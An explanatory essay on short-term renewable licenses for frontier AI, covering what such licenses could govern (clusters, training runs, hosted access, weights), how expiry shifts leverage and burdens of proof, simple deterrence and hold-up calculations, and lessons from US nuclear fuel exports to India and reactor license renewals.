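# Short-term renewable licenses for frontier AI: leverage, hoarding and racing

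## What is a short-term renewable license, and what in AI could be put under one?

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A short-term renewable license gives that permission until a stated date, and the holder must renew it by then or stop. Drivers, broadcasters, exporters and nuclear power plants all operate under licenses that expire, some after a few years and others after several decades. Researchers and campaigners have recently proposed licensing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) as well, and in some of their schemes the license would expire unless a regulator renewed it.

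A British driving license shows the parts of a short-term renewable license. It expires automatically when the driver turns 70, according to the charity Age UK's guide *How do I renew my driving licence at 70?*, and the driver must then renew it every three years. Those three years are the term. Renewal is a decision by the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) to grant three more, which depends partly on the driver's eyesight. Non-renewal is a decision to refuse, after which the license lapses. Revocation is when the agency withdraws a license before its term ends, for instance on medical grounds. US law makes the same distinctions. In the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, the definition of "licensing" lists grant, renewal, denial and revocation separately, and a license is any permit, certificate, approval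 "or other form of permission".

An expiring license differs most from an open-ended one when nobody acts, because it lapses while the open-ended one continues. To end an open-ended license, the authority has to notice a problem, gather evidence and defend a revocation against a holder who wants to carry on. To end an expiring license, the authority only has to decline to renew it, and the holder must apply before it expires, with forms and test results. If the authority is short of staff, a dangerous activity can continue for years under an open-ended license, while a harmless one may have to stop under an expiring license because no official processed the renewal.

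Lawmakers often soften that last result. Under the British government's guidance, *Renew your driving licence if you're 70 or over*, a driver may keep driving while DVLA considers the application, provided that a doctor supports it, the old license was valid and the application is less than a year old. A timely-renewal rule like this keeps an old license in force while the authority decides on an application made in time. This changes the default a good deal, because the driver no longer has to stop when the agency is slow.

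Expiry by default can matter even more when the license controls a machine. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe AI chips that would work only with a current license. They argue that expiry is the only reliable way to switch such a chip off remotely, because the owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop. An owner who blocked a new license would only disable their own chip.

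### Models, clusters and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it as a model that matches or exceeds today's most advanced models across many tasks. An unchanged model can therefore stop being a frontier model when better ones appear.

Developers make a model by training it. They feed a network of simple processing units billions or trillions of examples, and when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Those strengths are the model weights, a very long list of numbers. The weights, the model's design and some software are enough to run the model. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request.

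The main phase of training a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, though serving many customers at once still takes thousands. Anyone who obtains the weights can therefore skip training, the most expensive step.

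A compute cluster is a large group of linked AI chips used to train or run models. Developers prefer to gather the chips for a frontier model in one place (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Clusters of that size are too big and draw too much power to hide. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 chips in 2023, which by Sastry and colleagues' arithmetic would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

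Most people use AI models through hosted access. They send requests over a network, through an app or a programming interface, and the weights stay on the provider's machines. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Four things a license could cover

Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) identifies three stages of making a frontier system that a government could license: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would hold one to train a model there and later another to offer it to customers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists hardware, the creation of frontier systems and their dissemination. Together, the two lists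 give four activities: assembling hardware, training models, deploying them and distributing their weights. In 2026 the US government put the idea into practice by imposing a license requirement on two of Anthropic's models.

A license to operate a cluster would go to whoever runs the data center, often a cloud company that rents its machines to AI developers. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require one for cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 operations per second, and would make them track their hardware and check who their customers are. This threshold is low, because a cluster of that size running at full speed would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to perform the 10^25 operations at which ControlAI's separate training license begins. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration rescinded, set its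 reporting threshold for clusters a thousand times higher. A cluster at that threshold could do the same work in a little over a day.

If a cluster license lapsed, the owner would have to shut the machines down or shrink the cluster below the threshold, and every tenant's work would stop, even if the tenant had broken no rule. Sastry and colleagues estimate that most AI computing goes into running models, so ordinary customers would probably notice before researchers did. Rahman raises a separate problem, that new methods of distributed training could let a developer split one frontier-scale cluster into many sites, each below the regulator's threshold. Regulators could no longer detect these sites by their heat and electricity use, and would have to rely on monitoring networks and visiting in person.

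The developer would hold the license for a large training run. ControlAI proposes that applicants submit a detailed plan to reduce risk, with procedures for shutting down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments let companies accumulate very large amounts of computing power only if they comply, and that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a version in which developers register first and the companies that rent out chips check the registration before providing computing power.

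If a training license lapsed, the developer would have to halt any unfinished run. Training runs last weeks or months, so a 30-day license could come up for renewal partway through one, which some people see as the purpose of such a license and others as a problem with it. Halting need not waste the work, because developers save copies of the partly trained weights as they go and could resume after renewal. Models they had already finished would be unaffected. The license would also miss some advances. Bengio and colleagues observe that gains in capability have come increasingly from refinements after the main training phase and from extra computing at the time of use.

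Weights fit this kind of license poorly. A license to hold or transfer them would have to bind everyone with a copy, which might include the developer, a cloud company that hosts the model for others, and a bank that runs it on its own servers. When the license lapsed, transfers would have to stop and each holder would have to delete or lock away its copy. An inspector would struggle to verify that they had, because a second copy can sit on an ordinary storage drive and copying leaves no trace on the original. If the developer has published the weights, the authority has no list of holders. Sites that distribute models can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user can find a copy that somebody else kept.

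Hosted access is much simpler. The provider would hold the license, and if it lapsed the provider would stop answering requests. Anyone who had built a product on the model would lose access to it the same day, unless the license allowed for notice. ControlAI also proposes licensing the firms that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those that add no significant capability. Providers already withdraw models for reasons of their own, so customers with hosted access are used to end dates that somebody else sets. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on auditing hosted models, gives the example of OpenAI's announcement on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down a version of its gpt-4.1 model on 14 January 2027, which is shorter notice than its own policy provides for. Providers promise between zero and six months' notice for their generally available models.

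### Flows and stocks

The effect of letting a license lapse depends on what the licensee still has afterward. Some licenses cover a flow, meaning a continuing supply, such as answers from a hosted model, shipments of chips or fuel for a reactor. Others cover a stock, which the holder already has, such as weights copied onto its own drives or installed chips. An authority that refuses to renew a license can cut off a flow, but with a stock it ends only the legal right to use something the holder still has.

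The same good can be a flow or a stock, depending on the deal. A company that rents chips by the hour has a flow, and a company that bought them has a stock. A model is a flow to someone who queries it over a network and a stock to someone who has downloaded it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer in control of deployment can gate access, monitor use or roll a release back, and that it gives up these controls once it publishes the weights. A developer can publish a private model at any time but cannot make it private again. Even with hosted access, customers keep the answers they received. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

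Among stocks, chips are easier to police than weights. Sastry and colleagues stress that computing hardware is physical and only one user can use it at a time, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. They cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm as a warning about trying to control information. A government can send inspectors to a data center on its own soil or have the power cut, but it can do neither once the chips are in another country or the weights are on a drive nobody knows about. This is why there is interest in designs that would turn delivered chips back into something like a flow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a fixed number of operations and requiring fresh authorization once it had used them up. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*,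 the increments could be so small that withholding the next one would turn a model off.

### Leverage, or hoarding and racing

Writers on expiring permissions for AI expect very different things from them. Some expect leverage, meaning that the prospect of being refused renewal would change a licensee's conduct. Petrie and colleagues imagine a developer that violates a regulation and receives no new license. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the authority would approve or deny each request based on current levels of risk, the applicant's legal status and its compliance with safety protocols, so the conditions could change as the technology did. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also sees an economic incentive, since companies have a reason to comply if only certified developers from participating countries can get large-scale computing power.

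Others expect licensees to prepare for the refusal. They may hoard, building a stock of the licensed good while they still have permission so that a later refusal hurts less. They may race, speeding up development and making it less safe because they fear losing permission or being overtaken. People usually support these predictions with evidence from export controls on chips. Sastry and colleagues cite reports that China amassed chipmaking equipment and materials ahead of controls it expected. They also record a worry that the controls hastened China's progress toward making its own AI chips, and the reply that China was working toward independence long before the American restrictions of October 2022.

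When the parties are states, the fear is instability. Petrie and colleagues discuss countries that bind their own chips to agreed rules for a fixed period, each on condition that the other does the same. If one country's commitment expires before it renews, its rival has to guess whether the lapse is an oversight or a breakout. They suggest that each side renew some time before the old commitment expires, so that a missed renewal would warn the other that it may intend to leave. They also concede that whoever can set the rules on such chips could easily exert great power over how people use them. A country that distrusted this authority would have reason to stockpile chips outside the authority's control while it still could.

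## Why might an expiry date give a regulator leverage?

An expiry date turns a license holder back into an applicant, and applicants have the weaker position. The experience of two Chinese telecommunications companies in the United States shows the difference. China Mobile applied in 2011 for authorization to offer international service and had to go without it for eight years, until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused in 2019 because the Chinese government could exploit and control the company. The FCC later invoked the same concerns to revoke authorizations that China Telecom already held, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted in *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC* (2023). China Telecom had kept its permission until that revocation in 2021.

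Revoking a certificate also took more work than refusing one. Against a third carrier, China Unicom, the FCC issued an order to show cause, assessed the company's answers, held a hearing on paper and revoked its certificates in February 2022, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. China Unicom argued in court that the statute let the FCC issue a certificate, refuse one or attach conditions, but never mentioned revoking one. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024). If the certificates had carried an expiry date, the FCC could have waited for it and then used its power to refuse a certificate, which the statute plainly granted.

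### Who has to prove what

An expiry date can shift the burden of proof, as well as the burden of acting, from the regulator to the licensee. The U.S. Code places the burden of proof on the FCC in a hearing to revoke a broadcast license. In a hearing on an application, the FCC's *Nature of the hearing proceeding; burden of proof* (2021) places it on the applicant unless the order that set up the hearing provides otherwise.

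The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, and evidence about frontier AI often is. Smith writes that the science of evaluating AI systems is still in its infancy, that even leading developers find safety problems and new capabilities after deploying a model, and that machine learning expertise is mostly in industry and academia. An agency that had to prove a model dangerous would therefore need knowledge that the developer has and the agency lacks. At renewal, the developer would have to provide that knowledge or go without a license.

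Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so an authority that demanded proof would have to refuse everyone. The authority would instead have to ask for something a developer can produce, such as the results of specified tests, and the license would then be only as good as those tests.

Expiry does not by itself shift the burden of proof to the licensee. When the US government turns down an application for an explosives license, it has to show in any hearing that it had reason to believe the applicant was not entitled to one, even if the applicant has never held a license. The eCFR's *Burden of Proof*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, sets out this rule and treats refusal to renew together with revocation. The burden can also shift without expiry. The FCC revoked China Unicom's certificates after finding that the company had failed to dispel national security concerns,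 which comes close to asking the license holder to prove its innocence. Legislators who want licensees to carry the burden at renewal have to write that into the law.

### What US law owes a licensee

Congress put the main protections for licensees in 5 U.S.C. 558(c), part of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Imposition of sanctions; determination of applications for licenses*, 2017). Before an agency starts proceedings to revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". Agencies may skip this step if the holder acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires them to. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) gives the example of aviation officials suspending a pilot's license while they investigate an accident. China Telecom argued in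 the D.C. Circuit that the FCC owed it an opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance, and lost.

Courts do not extend this second chance to a licensee whose license has simply run out. *Administrative License Renewal and Due Process* (Winders, 2018) collects the cases. In one, a doctor's one-year appointment to examine pilots ended and the Federal Aviation Administration declined to renew it. A federal court in Hawaii held that the agency owed the doctor neither notice nor a chance to comply. The Constitution may still protect some licensees, because a person with a legal entitlement to a benefit can claim a fair procedure before losing it. A statute would probably create such an entitlement if it promised renewal to every developer who met a list of conditions, but probably not if it left renewal to the regulator's discretion.

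The federal timely-renewal rule, in the last sentence of section 558(c), removes much of the leverage an expiry date would give a regulator. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity has made a "timely and sufficient application" to renew, the license does not expire until the agency decides. The Department of Justice defended this in 1947 as a matter of fairness, since the licensee has done everything in its power and should not suffer for the agency's delay. Agencies keep some control, because they can require applications well in advance and define what counts as sufficient. The NRC's *Timely renewal* (1997), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule for uranium enrichment plants, defines sufficiency by listing what an application must address. New York protects licensees further. Under the New York State Senate's text of *Licenses*, the old license stays in force even after a refusal,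 until the last day on which the holder could ask a court to review the refusal.

A fixed term can run past its end date if the old permit stays in force while the regulator considers a renewal. Permits to discharge wastewater into American rivers last at most five years, and a discharger must apply for a new one at least 180 days before the old one expires. If the authority has a complete application but has not acted on it by the expiry date, the old permit is "administratively continued", as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts it. In its *NPDES Permit Status Reports*, named after the permit program, EPA counts a permit as backlogged if the authority has not reissued it within 180 days after expiry. By that measure, 44.3% of state-issued individual permits in New England were backlogged in October 2024, according to EPA's *FY 2024 End of Year NPDES Individual State-Issued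 Existing Permit Backlog* (2024). The share was 0.9% in Indiana and 67.3% in South Carolina under the same federal program, so much depends on how each state runs its office.

Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, reports that just over half of its permits are out of date and may not reflect current standards, even after it cut the backlog by more than 30% between 2019 and 2025. A discharger who expects a stricter permit benefits from every month of delay. The outdated permits have a nominal five-year term but have become open-ended.

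Congress exempted the government's functions under the Export Controls Act of 2018 from section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act and from that act's chapter on judicial review. Section 558 therefore does not keep an export license in force while officials consider a renewal, or require them to give notice before they withdraw one.

### How much the threat of refusal deters

A small formula gives a sense of how strong the leverage is. A licensee tempted to break the rules will compare its gain from the violation with what it expects to lose. If the only penalty is non-renewal, it complies when

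gain < q × r × V

Here q is the chance that the authority detects the violation, and r is the chance that it then refuses to renew. V is today's value of the profits the licensee would lose:

V = (yearly profit ÷ discount rate) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^T

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which the licensee marks down future money. Dividing a yearly profit by this rate gives the value of receiving that profit every year forever. T is the number of years left on the license. The second division accounts for the losses starting only when the license runs out.

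Suppose a developer earns $2bn a year under its license and discounts at 20%, a high rate that suits a risky business. Its profits are worth $10bn if they last forever. Suppose the authority detects half of all violations and refuses renewal to one in five of the violators it detects, so a violator has a one-in-ten chance of losing its license. With one year left, V is $8.3bn, and the threat deters any violation worth less than about $0.83bn to the developer. The table gives the same threshold for longer periods and for an authority that refuses four in five detected violators.

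| Years left on the license (T) | Largest gain deterred if r = 0.2 | Largest gain deterred if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.83bn | $3.33bn |
| 4 | $0.48bn | $1.93bn |
| 10 | $0.16bn | $0.65bn |

Shorter licenses deter more, but only up to a limit, and a credible threat of refusal can matter more than a short term. An authority that refused renewal to one in five detected violators would deter only violations that gain up to $1bn, even if the license expired tomorrow. An authority that refused four in five would deter violations that gain almost twice as much, even with four years left on the license.

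T is the number of years left, so it falls as the license runs. In this example, the holder of a four-year license has the least to fear just after a renewal, when the threshold is $0.48bn, and the most to fear just before the next one, when the threshold approaches $1bn. But violations late in the term are attractive for another reason, because the authority has little time to discover them before deciding on renewal. A timely-renewal rule also lengthens T. If a one-year license stays in force for three more years while officials consider the application, the developer should plan on T = 4.

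The US Department of Agriculture licensed animal dealers and exhibitors for one year at a time, but r was close to zero. A new applicant had to pass an inspection, while an existing licensee had only to pay a fee and send in a one-page form certifying its own compliance. On 27 May 2015, inspectors found violations of eleven different standards at Cricket Hollow Zoo in Iowa, affecting at least 77 animals, and the department renewed the zoo's license the same day. Winders also cites two internal audits, which found 49 and 28 renewals for facilities that officials knew to be in violation. The department argued that due process stood in the way of refusals and that it lacked the staff to check every licensee. Winders disputes both claims.

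*Animal Welfare Amendments to Licensing Provisions and to Requirements for Dogs* (2020), a rule from the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), lengthened the license term to three years and requires holders to pass an inspection to get the next license. APHIS allows three attempts within 60 days. An applicant who fails all three loses the fee and must wait at least six months before applying again, although existing licensees can keep operating while the agency decides an appeal. In the terms of the formula, the department accepted a larger T in exchange for an r above zero. Critics told the agency that three attempts were too many and that inspectors should arrive unannounced. APHIS replied that few applicants need all three attempts and that a scheduled visit lets them prepare their files. Scheduled visits also let licensees prepare their cages, which lowers the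 chance of detecting violations.

The formula leaves out every penalty except non-renewal. A fine of $1bn on each detected violator would add $0.5bn to the largest gain from a violation that the regulator could deter, which is more than non-renewal adds when the license has four years left and r is 0.2. Revoking a license mid-term would also add to that amount, because the violator's losses would start sooner.

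It also assumes the profits would continue forever, which is a strong assumption in a business where models go out of date quickly. If the developer expected its $2bn a year to stop after five years, a refusal four years from now would cost it only one year of profit, and the largest gain deterred would fall from $0.48bn to about $0.08bn. A developer might also value a violation at far more than any figure in the table if it believed that skipping a safety test would put it permanently ahead of its rivals. And a licensee that had stockpiled chips or weights would lose less than V if the authority refused to renew its license.

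### What the uncertainty costs an investor

The risk of refusal also reduces the value of investments by licensees who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a company spends $10bn on a compute cluster that will earn $4bn a year for five years, after running costs, and discounts future income at 10%. The cluster operates under a one-year license, and the company can never use it again if the authority refuses a renewal. If renewal is certain, the income is worth about $15.2bn today, $5.2bn more than the cluster cost. If the chance of renewal is 90% each year, the income is worth $12.7bn and about half of that gain is gone. At 70%, it is worth $9.0bn and the company should not build. The project breaks even when the yearly chance of renewal is just under 77%.

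With a 90% chance of passing each renewal, the cluster has about a 66% chance of passing all four required over five years. An investor therefore faces roughly a one-in-three chance of losing some of the income.

These figures assume that refusal is random. If the authority refused only licensees who broke clear rules, a careful company could be almost certain of renewal, and the license would cost it little more than the paperwork. The example also assumes that the cluster is worth nothing after a refusal. If the owner could sell the chips for $2bn after any refusal, the project with a 70% chance of renewal would be worth about $10.2bn and would just cover its cost. A company that could move the chips to another country, or run them in groups too small to need a license, would lose even less.

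Refusals that don't depend on a licensee's conduct weaken the authority's leverage too. Suppose the authority also refuses one law-abiding licensee in ten every year. For the developer with $2bn a year and one year left, the license is now worth less, because the developer may lose it anyway, and breaking the rules adds less to the risk of losing it. The largest gain from breaking the rules that the threat of refusal can deter falls from $0.83bn to about $0.28bn.

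### Hold-up

A company would accept more costly conditions once it has spent the money on construction. Before construction, an owner sure of renewal would turn down any conditions that cost it more than the $5.2bn gain. At the first renewal date, it has already spent the $10bn and has four years of income ahead, worth $12.7bn at that point. It would then accept conditions costing almost that much, minus whatever it could sell the chips for, because refusing would mean losing the income.

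Economists call this hold-up, and first analyzed it in contracts between private firms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 toward the purchase price. Once installed, the press would earn only $1,000 a day after running costs if moved elsewhere, and the next-best customer nearby would pay $3,500. The publisher can then claim hard times and cut his payment to a little over $3,500, and the owner does best to accept. With no other customer nearby, the publisher could cut it to about $2,500.

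Klein and colleagues build on Oliver Williamson, who wrote of "ex post small numbers opportunism" in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975). A company may have many possible partners before it signs a deal, but few or none once it has invested in working with one of them. A licensing authority is an extreme case, since there is usually only one.

An authority could use this leverage for its intended purpose, such as making a developer repair a serious security flaw. It could also use it to demand concessions unrelated to safety, and an investor cannot know in advance which it will do. Klein and colleagues note that this problem is relevant to investment in politically unstable countries, where companies worry about how the government will treat their property once they have built there. They expect firms to protect themselves by investing less in assets that tie them to one partner, keeping standby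 facilities and holding larger inventories. For AI companies, that would mean building fewer clusters under the authority's jurisdiction or stockpiling chips.

They consider two remedies, common ownership and a long-term contract. The contract may be a written guarantee or an unwritten understanding that a party who cheats will lose future business. They observe that a contract for a single transaction does not solve the problem. That limitation is the main economic argument against very short licenses for expensive things. The argument applies much less to hosted access to a finished model than to a data center with its own power supply. The developer has already paid for the model's training and can often sell the model elsewhere, but the data center cannot be moved.

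### Whether the authority can afford to refuse

Klein and colleagues note that the owner of the press can also hold up the publisher, because a newspaper that cannot print tomorrow's edition suffers at once. The owner might invent a breakdown to get a higher price. Even an illegal threat to remove the press is credible, since the damage would come long before a court could act. Klein and colleagues suggest this may be why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and use a printer anywhere in the country, generally do not.

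A large AI developer may have the same relationship to the public. If hospitals, banks and government offices run on its model and could not replace it for months, non-renewal would hurt them first. Suppose the authority estimates that renewing a violator's license carries a 1% chance of a $100bn accident, an expected harm of $1bn, and that shutting off the model would cost its users $3bn. If the authority weighs only the $1bn against the $3bn, it will renew. The developer can make the same calculation, so it will expect renewal and see no reason to comply. In the formula, r is then near zero, however short the license is.

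Refusing to renew a license can disrupt the developer's customers, so the authority has the least leverage over the licensees that matter most, and developers have a reason to become hard to replace. The authority may also sincerely promise to refuse violators and then break the promise, because by the renewal date the violation is in the past and the disruption is still to come. It can reduce that disruption by requiring notice periods or by making sure that customers can switch to another provider.

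Concern for its reputation might help a regulator carry out a threat to refuse renewal. Refusing one violator shows the others that the threat is real, which may outweigh the immediate disruption. This argument is strongest when there are thousands of licensees, as in the animal trade, where one closure has little effect. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the regulator would have few chances to establish such a reputation, and each refusal would remove a large part of the supply.

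## What did fixed terms do in nuclear licensing?

Governments license exports of nuclear fuel and the operation of nuclear plants at home. A fuel license controls a continuing supply, because a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two and stops without it. An operating license usually covers an existing plant that cost billions and cannot be moved. The United States used fuel licenses to press India to change its nuclear policy, with very little success. At home, American regulators have renewed reactor licenses almost routinely. Canada's reactor license terms were once the shortest in the world, but its latest is ten times as long.

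### Fuel for Tarapur

India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, has two American-built reactors. They run on low-enriched uranium, which contains a few percent of the isotope uranium-235 instead of the natural 0.7%. India could not make this fuel, so it negotiated an agreement under which the United States would supply the plant for 30 years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the US Congress's nuclear oversight body, examined the agreement in September 1963. India accepted safeguards at the plant, meaning inspections and record checks to confirm that nobody diverts material to weapons. Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies' *Who's a Nuclear Threat* (1983) still described the 30-year supply as a contractual obligation.

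The agreement promised India fuel for 30 years, but each shipment needed its own export license. From 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was responsible for these licenses.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and Tarapur was not involved, but the test made Congress doubt every nuclear export to India, and shipments began to fall behind schedule. In March 1978 the Indian prime minister told the Parliament of India (1978) that 7.6 tonnes of fuel due the previous September had been held up while Congress considered a nonproliferation bill. American experts had helped draw up the delivery schedule, and President Jimmy Carter had promised the same parliament in January that the fuel would come.

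Carter signed the bill that month as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Its main condition was that countries without recognized nuclear weapons could receive American nuclear exports only if all their peaceful nuclear activities were under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. India had accepted safeguards at Tarapur but refused them at several facilities it had built itself. The act therefore added a condition to a 15-year-old deal after India had built a power station that depended on the fuel, which economists would call hold-up, whatever the merits of the condition.

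The act had a grace period. The condition applied to license applications filed more than 18 months after the act became law (after 10 September 1979), or to shipments that would begin more than two years after it became law. Applicants filed for two more Tarapur consignments in September 1978 and August 1979, the second only weeks before the filing deadline. Joseph Nye, a senior State Department official, had told Congress that a recipient country had two years to put everything under safeguards. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1980, the State Department submitted an interpretation of the condition that exempted both applications. According to an NRC paper from that year, this appeared to be a change from the government's earlier position.

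The NRC delayed its decision partly because the Indian government had fallen. In August 1979 the NRC asked the State Department what the change meant for India's policy on nuclear explosives, and the department replied the following May (U.S. State Department, 1980). The NRC then refused the licenses, and on 19 June Carter overrode it by executive order. Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, told Congress he was authorizing 39,718 kg of fuel and some replacement parts. The older application had been pending for 21 months.

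Carter's reasons for supplying the fuel, quoted in ThePrint, show how little leverage the United States had. He feared that if it refused, India would claim that the Americans had broken the 1963 agreement, and that India was therefore free to reprocess the fuel it already had, which means chemically extracting plutonium from used fuel. If about half a percent of the used fuel were plutonium, the 1980 consignment alone would eventually contain some 200 kg, and the IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Because India already had the used fuel, Carter kept supplying fresh fuel to keep the safeguards in force.

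Congress could block the shipment of nuclear fuel to India only if both chambers voted against it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the full House all voted against it. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie had argued that the sale was needed to keep some influence over India's nuclear policy, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*. On 24 September 1980 the Senate let the shipment go by 48 votes to 46, according to Time's *Carter Pulls One Out*, so two changed votes would have stopped it. India expressed its thanks, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, but made no new commitments. The White House statement on the vote, Carter's *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), still mentioned discussions toward bringing all of India's facilities under safeguards.

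American officials were already looking for another country to supply India. *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, a paper for a meeting of the American Historical Association, reports that they wanted a supplier other than the Soviet Union because Washington worried about India's closeness to Moscow. By late 1979 they had settled on France, which took over in 1982. The paper attributes much of the Carter administration's trouble to India's refusal to compromise on safeguards. It also argues that Washington could no longer put nonproliferation first by 1980, when Indira Gandhi was prime minister again and the United States had become involved in Afghanistan.

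India kept the safeguards at Tarapur and left the American fuel unreprocessed, both of which it had already agreed to in 1963. It did not open its other facilities to inspectors or join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. In 2006, after 28 years in which India never met the inspection condition, Congress let the president waive several provisions of American nuclear export law for India. A new cooperation agreement took effect in December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India put its civilian reactors under safeguards but not its weapons facilities.

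It is hard to see how the Tarapur licenses could have restrained India's nuclear program, since most of India's reactors ran on natural uranium and did not need American fuel. Defenders of the policy can still point out that India did not test again until 1998, and that a supplier who keeps talking to the buyer may restrain a program in ways that leave no record. The licenses failed because India could do without American fuel or get fuel elsewhere, and because the United States had other reasons to stay friendly.

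### Did unreliable supply build Europe's enrichment industry?

Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium. In the 1960s, nearly all reactors outside the communist world that needed enriched fuel depended on American plants. By the 1980s, two European groups were competing with those plants. People who distrust short-term permissions often say this happened because the Americans proved unreliable and their customers built their own plants, which is partly right.

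The most damaging event involved contracts for enriching uranium, not licenses. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sold enrichment from three government plants under long contracts, and in the summer of 1974 it ran out of capacity to sell. In a transcript that the NRC holds, an official recalled that the agency had 323,000 megawatts of power stations under contract, the most the three plants could supply even after planned upgrades, and said, "We closed the order book." That is about 320 large reactors, more than three times as many as the United States has now. The AEC offered some customers only conditional contracts. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the agency had allocated the remaining capacity, and one policy issue it discussed was maintaining American leverage abroad.

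From 1974, a customer planning to open a reactor in the early 1980s could no longer be sure of American fuel for it. The 1978 act then added conditions to existing agreements. Officials from West Germany and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, complained to the NRC early in 1979. NRC staff reported growing dissatisfaction in Europe with American requirements, which were perceived there as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive". The NRC staff thought this might lead Europe to become more independent, and Department of Energy staff worried about the effect on sales of enriched uranium.

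The European plants were under way before either event, though. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop centrifuge enrichment together, which produced the company Urenco. France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1973. According to Hansard (1974), the record of British parliamentary debates, the three Urenco governments had approached France by February 1974 about coordinating the expansion of European capacity. The United States stopped taking new orders several months later.

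Governments had other motives too. They expected nuclear power to grow enormously, especially after the 1973 oil shock, and that growth would require new plants. A history by WISE, an antinuclear campaign group, stresses that enrichment began as a military technology and had been mainly an American and Soviet monopoly, which was reason enough for European governments to want their own. The United States also faced Soviet competition. *Proposed Amendment to the Euratom Cooperation Act of 1958* (1973), the record of a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearing on Euratom's fuel supply, includes a newspaper article about a Soviet offer of uranium to Japan.

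Unreliable American supply therefore cannot have started European enrichment. It probably helped the European plants win orders, and it made a large Eurodif easier to justify. Eurodif's plant could do 10.8 million separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) a year, enough for about 90 large reactors at roughly 120,000 units each. The European Commission (2004) still ranked it as Europe's largest enrichment plant a quarter of a century after it opened.

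The 1978 act took effect when buyers already had alternatives, which matters for anyone who hopes to use expiring licenses on AI chips or models. An exporter that adds conditions while it has a monopoly can expect some compliance and some investment in substitutes, but if rivals are already building plants, the new conditions mostly drive customers to them.

### American reactors

The US government initially licenses a power reactor for 40 years and can extend the license by 20 years at a time. The 40-year term was based on economic and antitrust considerations, not on engineers' estimates of how long a reactor would last. It gives the owner time to pay off the plant before needing a renewal, which largely removes the hold-up problem. Licenses for hospitals, laboratories and factories that use radioactive materials are shorter, typically 15 years.

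Nearly all of the country's 94 commercial reactors have had their licenses extended, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and 25 had received a second extension by June 2026, which allows them to run for up to 80 years. The NRC renewed 13 reactor licenses in 2025 alone, and it has never refused to renew a power reactor's license after a full review. This record makes renewal look easier than it is, because owners of weak plants tend to close them or withdraw their applications, and because applicants have to commit to programs for inspecting and replacing aging parts. Still, an owner looking at the record will not see refusal as a serious risk.

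Owners also renew very early. The operator of Calvert Cliffs in Maryland applied in April 1998 and received its new license in March 2000, according to the NRC's list of completed applications, although the first unit's extra 20 years did not begin until July 2014. From 2000, the next possible refusal was 34 years away. At a 10% discount rate, income that starts in 34 years is worth about 4% of the same income starting now, so even the certainty of refusal would have deterred very little.

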